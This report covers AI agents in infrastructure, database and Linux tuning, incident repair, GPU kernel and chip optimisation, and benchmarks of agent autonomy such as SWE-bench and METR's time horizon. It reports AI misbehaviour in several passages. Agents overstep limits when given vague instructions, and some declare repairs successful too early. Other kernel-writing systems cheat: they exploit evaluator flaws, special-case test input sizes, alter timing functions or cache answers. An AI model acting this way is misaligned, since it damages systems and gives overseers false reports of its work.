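Engineers often describe the machines and programs they want in a text file called an *infrastructure definition*. The hospital's file might specify three copies of the booking program, each with two gigabytes of memory. Software such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, then starts and stops copies until the system matches the file. An agent can write this file much as it writes code. It can check the format and often preview the changes, but neither step shows whether two gigabytes will be enough on a busy Monday morning.

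The other danger is that an agent fills gaps in its instructions with guesses. If an engineer asks it to free disk space, it might delete old backups. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Ji and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents vague instructions for this kind of work, the agents overstepped their limits in 56% to 68% of runs.

Tuning for speed is easier to check, because the agent can change a setting and time the result. The difficulty is the number of combinations. The database PostgreSQL has more than 300 settings, and even ten settings with ten values each allow ten billion combinations. Conventional tuners often use *Bayesian optimisation*. They try a few combinations, fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the settings, test the most promising combination, and repeat. *GPTuner* (2023) added a language model that first reads the manuals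 to find sensible ranges, which leaves fewer combinations to search.

This works only as well as the manuals do. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that PostgreSQL's default estimate of how slow it is to read data from scattered places on a disk dates from spinning disks, and is far too high for many modern ones. The common advice to give the database's cache a quarter of the memory is the same whatever the database is used for.

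The team gave GPTuner measurements in place of the manuals. On small machines, they varied 116 settings one at a time and found that only 15 mattered much. They then tested which of those 15 affected one another, since two settings that compete for the same memory have to be tuned together. The table shows the change in performance from PostgreSQL's default settings.

| Type of work | Small machine, using manuals | Small machine, using measurements | Large server, using manuals | Large server, using measurements |
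|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, mostly reading | +9.0% | +10.4% | −54.2% | −3.3% |
| Transactions, mostly writing | +16.5% | +19.7% | −56.4% | −10.6% |
| Analysis of large tables | −3.2% | +2.9% | −54.7% | +4.2% |

The measurements helped a little on the machines they came from. On the large server they mainly prevented a disaster, and for transactions, leaving the defaults alone would still have been better. The process took about 11,000 test runs, which a cloud company with thousands of similar databases could justify but a single hospital probably couldn't.

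An agent can also read the database's source code. MySQL, another database, has a setting for how long a task pauses before checking again whether a record it needs is free. GPTuner found only the permitted range, 0 to 1,000, in the manual. In *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model trace the setting through the code. The model found that long pauses can waste processor time, while short ones can make the system switch between tasks too often. That suggests whether to raise or lower the setting once you know where the processor is spending its time. Their system tests such hypotheses on a running database and turns the successful ones into rules. On average it performed 19.9% better than the next-best tuner and found its best settings about seven times as fast.

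*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) let language models adjust up to 41 settings in the Linux operating system while programs were running. After each five-second measurement, the model could propose a change, and ordinary software blocked invalid ones. Across 13 workloads, performance was 72.5% better than with the default settings, for about $0.20 in model fees per session.

The team also reports a lead of 153% over the best conventional tuner, which finished 31.9% below the defaults. The lead is the ratio of the two results relative to the defaults (1.725 / 0.681 = 2.53). Much of the gap comes from two workloads where the conventional tuner overloaded the system, which never recovered. In one, the tuner had tried to set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum, which a model that can interpret the settings can rule out without trying it. Without those two workloads,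 the AI's gain over the defaults was 87% and the conventional tuner's was 51%, a lead of about 24%.

Even that result may be unusually good. *TuneAgent* (Lin and Li, 2025) also used language models to tune Linux and reports an improvement of at most 5.6%. The gain depends heavily on the workload and on how badly the default settings suit it.

### Finding out what broke

When a live service fails, an engineer has to work out which of perhaps dozens of programs is at fault and repair it without losing data. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) staged 90 failures in running systems and gave agents access to the logs, measurements and controls. The agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of the failures and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent, the model and the amount of distracting background trouble. They sometimes repaired a failure they had misdiagnosed, because they recognised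 a familiar symptom and tried a remedy that happened to work.

OpenAI's Codex agent correctly diagnosed and repaired 58% of the failures taken from older benchmarks, but only 15% of the failures of new kinds, which included hardware faults and combinations of problems. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, the agents diagnosed a fault in the application and never examined the disk.

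Those models date from early 2026. In October, Fu and colleagues reported results for newer models on 20 repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the best single configuration reached 64.3%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the standard was stricter. A repair had to keep working under continued traffic and, where relevant, after a restart. It also had to leave protected data intact and change nothing outside the agent's permissions.

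The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, out of an hour allowed. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still clearing or duplicate records remained. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, often because it had kept changing things after the fix. Setting the models to reason for longer raised the success rate only from 39% to 44%. Training may partly explain the failures, since most coding tasks end once the tests pass.

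Real operations teams also face several problems at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. An agent got a third of the credit for linking a fault to its alerts, a third for locating the cause and a third for repairing it. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100, and no system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A simple rule-based program with no AI came second with 33.5. The test was deliberately harsher than a normal hour, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. The team also used cheaper models, so stronger ones would probably score higher. Still, the result suggests that existing rule-based tools are serious competitors to AI agents.

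None of these three tests included human engineers. Fu and colleagues cite one that did, DBA-Bench (Chen and colleagues, 2026). Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the database faults in that test, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Anthropic's accounts of its own operations are more encouraging. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. The problem suited an agent well because it had a single cause and each test had a clear result. Fast repairs matter to an AI company because crashed training jobs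 can leave expensive chips idle as well as take up engineers' time.

In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in the API, the service other companies' software uses to reach the models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix, which is plausible for bugs in other people's code. But as with the Bun port, the work would not otherwise have been done, so the company did not save those four years.

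Cases like these show, as no benchmark can, that an agent can do the job on a real system with real consequences. A company can also measure the fall in errors from its logs. But Anthropic sells the model and chose the examples, and a company whose agent solved only one incident in ten could publish equally impressive ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents Claude failed to solve or made worse.

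## How does AI improve the software and chips that AI runs on?

If an AI company cuts the computing time needed for training by 10%, it can train a better model on the same chips. An AI system that finds such a saving directly helps improve its successor, without having to make engineers more productive first.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by a process resembling evolution (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). An engineer supplies a program that already runs, even a crude one, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an *evaluator*, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.

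The loop then starts. Ordinary software picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, each listing lines to find and their replacements. The software applies the edits to the parent, the evaluator scores the new program, and the program and its score go into the database for use in later rounds. Many rounds run at once.

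The database holds several separate populations and preserves good programs of different kinds, because a search that kept only the top scorer would soon get stuck on small variations of one idea. To save computing power, the evaluator can test each program on easy cases first and run the more demanding cases only on programs that pass. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger model contributes fewer but better ones.

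The team also tried AlphaEvolve with parts removed. On a mathematical task, it did worse when every prompt started from the original program or when it used only a small model. The second result matters for the feedback loop because it means that improving Gemini also improves AlphaEvolve.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

One early use was in Google's data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if most of its processor cores are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

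score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms are smallest when the shares are equal. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
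| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 core, 48 GB |

The job goes to machine A, which still has a useful mix of cores and memory afterwards. Machine B would have been left with 48 GB that few jobs could use. The team tested the formula in a simulator and on recent data that the search had not used, then introduced it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

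AlphaEvolve also worked on a *kernel*, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices (large grids of numbers), and such multiplication makes up most of a language model's computation. A chip has little very fast memory, so the kernel splits the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of the shapes that Google's engineers needed, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%.

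Amdahl's law explains the difference between the kernel's speedup and the reduction in total training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total (0.01 / 0.19), so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5%. On a three-month training run, 1% is less than a day.

The saving in engineers' time was larger. Such work usually takes several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, but both say that AlphaEvolve needed days. AlphaEvolve also made part of another heavily tuned kernel run 32% faster. That kernel computes attention, the operation that lets a model relate each token to the others. The team called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loop took months.

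A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Experts had probably paid less attention to Klarna's code than to Google's, which left more to improve.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

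The starting point matters even more in a test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

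The task stayed the same, so the comparison between models is good evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work within a year. The comparison with people is less exact, because a person achieves a fourfold improvement in about a working day and might get much further in a month.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup for real training. To make a program 52 times as fast, an agent has to speed up the parts that take up at least 98% of the program's running time. That is feasible in a small program with plenty of waste, but the code that trains leading models has much less. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model used about 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. Even perfect engineering could have made that run only about 2.5 times as fast unless the researchers changed the calculation, for example by using a training method that needs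 fewer steps.

### OpenAI's account of its own models

OpenAI's savings were mostly in serving, or running a finished model for users. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that the company's GPT‑5.6 Sol model rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses in production and found calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. OpenAI credits its kernel work with cutting the total cost of serving by 20%, so the same chips can handle 1.25 times as much work.

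Sol also improved speculative decoding. A language model normally makes one full pass through its billions of numbers for each token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small *draft model* predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model needs fewer passes when more of the predictions are right. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's structure, then started and monitored its training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

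This is close to a small-scale version of the feedback loop, since Sol ran the research and training for a component that makes Sol itself cheaper to run. But the component is small, and OpenAI does not say that Sol ran the training of a main model. Elsewhere, it describes the work as part of "a human-led process". The company had no control group, so we can't tell from the 20% how much its engineers would have saved without Sol.

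### Speedups that turned out to be false

Kernels for GPUs, the chips that most AI companies use, are a popular test of these abilities because a small gain is valuable and a program can measure it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for writing AI programs. Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they did not do what Sakana had said. The system had found a flaw in the evaluator that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised and tightened its tests, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

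Newer models have found simpler tricks. One standard task is to speed up an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The usual test inputs contain no negative numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 had written a kernel that checked whether an input was the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a measured speedup of 374 times.

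The team reran the benchmark's 250 problems with larger, smaller and negative inputs, and switched on a fast mode for matrix multiplication that PyTorch users can enable with one line of code. GPT‑5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model did better. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch, not from catching cheats.

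An average of 0.88 still understates how useful the kernels are, because GPT‑5.5 beat PyTorch on about half of the problems and an engineer would use its kernels only for those. The models also had to write each kernel without running it. Agents can test and revise their work, but they also cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels from agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other kernels changed the function that measured time, or saved the right answers during the correctness check and reused them during the timed run.

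### How good are the real kernels?

With better checks, agents do produce very fast kernels. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that started from slow kernels for the attention operation, which specialists have spent years optimising. Its new kernels were 10% faster than the best alternative on one generation of Nvidia chips and 7% faster on the next. They beat open-source kernels by a larger margin. On the newer chips, Nvidia's library was still faster at processing long prompts and at generating text for many users at once, which are a large part of serving a model.

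On less familiar operations, agents can write code that runs far below the hardware's maximum speed. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 30 operations taken from the records of a working data centre. The best agent reached only about 10% of that maximum, mainly because the agents lacked specialist knowledge. In a case study, a separate agent with access to expert notes and example kernels matched or beat hand-tuned code.

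How much people contribute therefore depends partly on what counts as a contribution. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote every kernel but could draw on a set of optimisation techniques. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared agents that worked alone with agents that received suggested directions and good examples from human experts. The guided agents produced faster kernels throughout. But an expert can write down such advice once and use it for many kernels, so agents that rely on it can still do most of the work.

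### Research on computer systems

AlphaEvolve's method also works for problems that researchers would normally write papers about. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three similar open-source systems to ten such problems in areas like networks, databases and cloud computing. Most runs took a few hours and cost no more than $30, though a researcher first had to spend a few hours to a few days setting up the problem.

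One of the problems concerned *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Companies spread the experts over many GPUs. Some experts are much busier than others, so the software has to keep rearranging them to balance the load. DeepSeek's public program took 693 milliseconds to do this, and a private one from a leading AI company took 19.5 milliseconds. The AI-written version took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times as fast as the private one, and balanced the load equally well.

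Part of its solution was to sort the experts by load and assign them to GPUs in a zigzag order. Suppose six experts with loads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 go to three GPUs. Assigning them from left to right both times gives the GPUs totals of 9, 7 and 5. Going from right to left the second time gives each GPU a total of 7. In this run, the zigzag began to help only after the system had applied it at several stages of the program. The method also improved quickly. Two months earlier, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a fivefold speedup on the same problem.

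As with Gemini's kernel, the speedup applies to only one part of serving the model. The other results were mixed. The AI's method for running jobs on cheap, unreliable cloud machines saved on average 6% more than the best published method, but the AI failed to match the published method for moving data between clouds.

The same limit applies to the research process. In a survey, 31 doctoral students in the field reported spending about 40% of their time designing and evaluating solutions, and the rest choosing problems, building the test set-up and writing papers. Even if AI did that 40% instantly, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Coding agents can also help with the rest, but a search like this needs a good evaluator before it can start. Cheng and colleagues mostly used simulators, and an algorithm that exploits an error in the simulator will score well without helping the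 real system.

### Chip design

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in text, using languages such as Verilog, so a language model can edit a design much as it edits a program. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The software that turns such text into a physical circuit independently made the same saving, so the edit mattered less than it sounds. Google DeepMind says that by May 2026 engineers were using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, and that one of its circuits had gone into the next generation of the chip. The company gives no figure for how much that circuit helped.

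A longer-running dispute concerns AlphaChip, an earlier Google system that decides where to put large blocks, such as memory, on a chip. It places the blocks one at a time and, though not a language model, learns by reinforcement from an estimate of how long and crowded the wires will be. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in under six hours it could produce a layout at least as good as one that engineers had spent months on. Google has used its layouts in several generations of TPU.

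In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. A commercial program generally produced better layouts, and so did simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. The chip designer Igor Markov later argued that the *Nature* paper had omitted details and comparisons that readers needed to judge its claims. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped the training too soon. *Nature* reviewed the paper and published an addendum in 2024, but did not retract it.

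Google's objection is serious because prior training was central to the original method. But if the advantage depends on training with Google's private designs, outsiders can't easily confirm it. Google's use of the layouts shows that its engineers find them good enough to manufacture. Showing that AlphaChip also beats the best conventional tools would take an open comparison on modern chips, with the same time and computing power for each.

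### Fast and slow returns

A company can start using a new kernel as soon as it passes the tests, and go back to the old one if something goes wrong. Researchers benefit within days if the kernel speeds up serving or experiments, but if it speeds up training, they have to wait for the next model, which can take months.

Improvements to chips take years to arrive. Skilled engineers spend months rewriting the circuit descriptions to save power and space, and Novikov and colleagues note that the whole design often takes years. The factory then needs several more months to make the chips, which still have to be installed in data centres. A mistake can mean repeating much of this, so designers check their work thoroughly before manufacturing starts. If AI cuts two months from a three-year project, the new chip arrives only about 6% sooner, and the chips already in use don't improve.

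AI can also help put new chips to use sooner. A new chip is of little use until somebody writes fast kernels for it, and models' training data contains little about a company's private chips because public code rarely mentions them. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that makes up for this by using stored information about each chip. Meta uses the agent to write kernels for its own processors as well as for Nvidia's and AMD's.

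### One-off savings and gains that compound

OpenAI says that its efficiency gains compound, and they do in the sense that successive savings multiply. Three separate cuts of 20% would leave the cost at about half (0.8³ = 0.51). But engineers could have made the same three cuts without AI. For the feedback loop to accelerate, each saving also has to help produce the next one, so that later savings arrive sooner or are larger than they otherwise would be.

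Suppose a company uses half of its chips for serving and half for research, then finds a way to serve the same demand with 20% fewer chips. Moving the spare chips to research gives it 20% more computing power, which makes research about 8.5% faster by the rule of thumb that Kwa uses. Research then stays at that speed unless the extra research leads to further savings. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% saving is smaller. If Google's computing power were tripling each year, it would grow by that much in a little over two days.

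Savings in any one program also run out. A kernel that reaches half of the chip's maximum speed can double in speed only once more. New chips and new kinds of model need new kernels, so an agent that writes them in days saves time with every new generation. But it mostly helps kernels reach the hardware's limit earlier and can't raise that limit.

We can't tell from Anthropic's test whether such gains compound, because every model starts from the same slow code. A better test would give each new model the code its predecessor had already optimised. OpenAI could do something similar with its draft model. The gains are compounding if Sol's successors each save another 15% in less time than the last, but if the next one saves only 2%, Sol had already found most of the available savings.

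## How much software work can AI complete on its own?

Sumner's agents translated half a million lines of code in 11 days, but he watched them for most of that time and stepped in when they went wrong. To find out what agents can finish without that help, researchers give them a task, leave them alone and check the result. The two best-known measures are SWE-bench, which counts how many bugs a model fixes, and METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of task an agent can complete.

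### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets one report or request and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its changes. Some of these tests fail on the unfixed code and pass only after a correct fix. Others already pass, and they catch changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

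The early scores were in the low single digits, partly because some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct fixes and some of its reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By August 2025 the best score on this set was about 75%, and six months later it was 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped using the benchmark, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

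OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the model must make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. The tests require a new function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

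The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500), so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. To score much higher, it would need to guess luckily or already know the answers. It may well know them, since the projects are public. OpenAI found that GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite parts of the original reports or fixes. GPT‑5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and that came from a later version of the software.

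Memorization probably doesn't explain most of the rise in scores, because the older models with very low scores had also trained on public code. But the last few points are weak evidence of ability, and a percentage doesn't measure how large a job the model can handle.

### Rating tasks by human time

METR addresses that last problem by rating each task according to how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies,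 takes 8 hours.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks longer than a minute, under the same conditions as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR had no usable times for a task, its staff estimated the human time.

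Each agent then tries every task several times. Agents mostly succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and METR chooses h and β to fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, the success rate follows a backward S-shaped curve from near 100% to near zero.

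In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, had the longest horizon METR had measured: 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers determine the curve, which gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (t/289)^β) for a task of t minutes. The success rate is 0.8 at 27 minutes, so (27/289)^β must equal 0.25, which makes β about 0.585. For a two-hour task, (120/289)^0.585 is about 0.60, so the success rate is 1/1.60, or about 63%.

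| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The decline is gradual, so by this curve the model would finish a third of the tasks that take a person two working days and still fail a fifth of those that take 27 minutes. Extending the curve puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. The formula isn't reliable at that extreme, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. But the estimate gives some sense of how much shorter than the 50% horizon tasks would have to be before you could rely on the model's work without checking it.

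The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's success rate varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT‑5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

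A task also has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This helps explain how agents could port Bun, a job of perhaps three engineer-years, when no model had a measured horizon of more than a few days. The agents could mostly handle each file or compiler error separately, and Sumner supervised the project.

### The trend

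From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth has been faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures in METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

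If that pace held, the horizon would pass 167 hours, or one working month, around September 2027. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

Such projections start from the least certain part of the chart. For Opus 4.5, METR's 95% confidence interval initially ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. With the larger set of tasks, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

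METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few failures, it is hard to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new tasks are meant to raise that limit.

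METR also gave the models work that no program can score, and they did worse on it. The models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score work, but a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to it.

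### Are the human times right?

Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizons, and Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the times are badly flawed. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin also found that 11 of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's main collection had public solutions, which the models might have memorised.

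METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating everybody else, which weakens the complaint about pay. The small sample is a weakness. But an error that changes all task times by the same proportion moves the whole trend line without changing its slope. If METR's contractors worked too slowly and every task should take half as long, every horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same, and at the current pace the models make up the difference in 3.6 months. The trend changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length, or if memorisation helps newer models more than older ones. Witkin's evidence doesn't settle whether memorisation has this effect.

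In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including them made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, because their failures imply that the tasks were harder than METR had assumed.

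No one had tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth is probably faster than the chart suggests. The evidence is thinnest for the long tasks, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Another problem is the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

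The leading models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years was probably less impressive than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes it risky to assume that a doubling from 27 hours to 54 will mean the same as earlier doublings, though they do not challenge the exponential trend.

### What the tasks leave out

Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. A program has to be able to score every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with another agent. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a situation that changes while you work. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

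On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the paper's main result. METR replies that the trend was much the same for both halves. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from January 2023 to May 2025, whether the tasks were messy or tidy. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers success rates without slowing their improvement, at least up to a messiness score of 8, but a lot of real work would score higher.

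METR measures how long tasks take contractors who are new to them. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of work by somebody who already knew the project. METR recommends thinking of its human times as those of a new hire or a freelancer.

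### Would anybody merge the result?

Automated scoring doesn't show whether the people responsible for a project would accept the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

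Reviewers sometimes disagree about human work too. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

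Some of the rejected fixes were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. With Claude Opus 4, more of the failures involved only code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but most of that difference disappears when only the models that were the best available at their release are counted. So the study gives good reason to think that SWE-bench scores overstate how often maintainers would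 accept an agent's code, but much less reason to think that the gap is widening.

### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, AI companies began publishing how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these figures to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart.

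Naam calculates that those projections are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Only part of that gap comes from METR's measurements. The longest 80% horizon he shows on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. He projects from there to the present using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles for every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If that rule has stopped working, the error is in the projection rather than in METR's tests.

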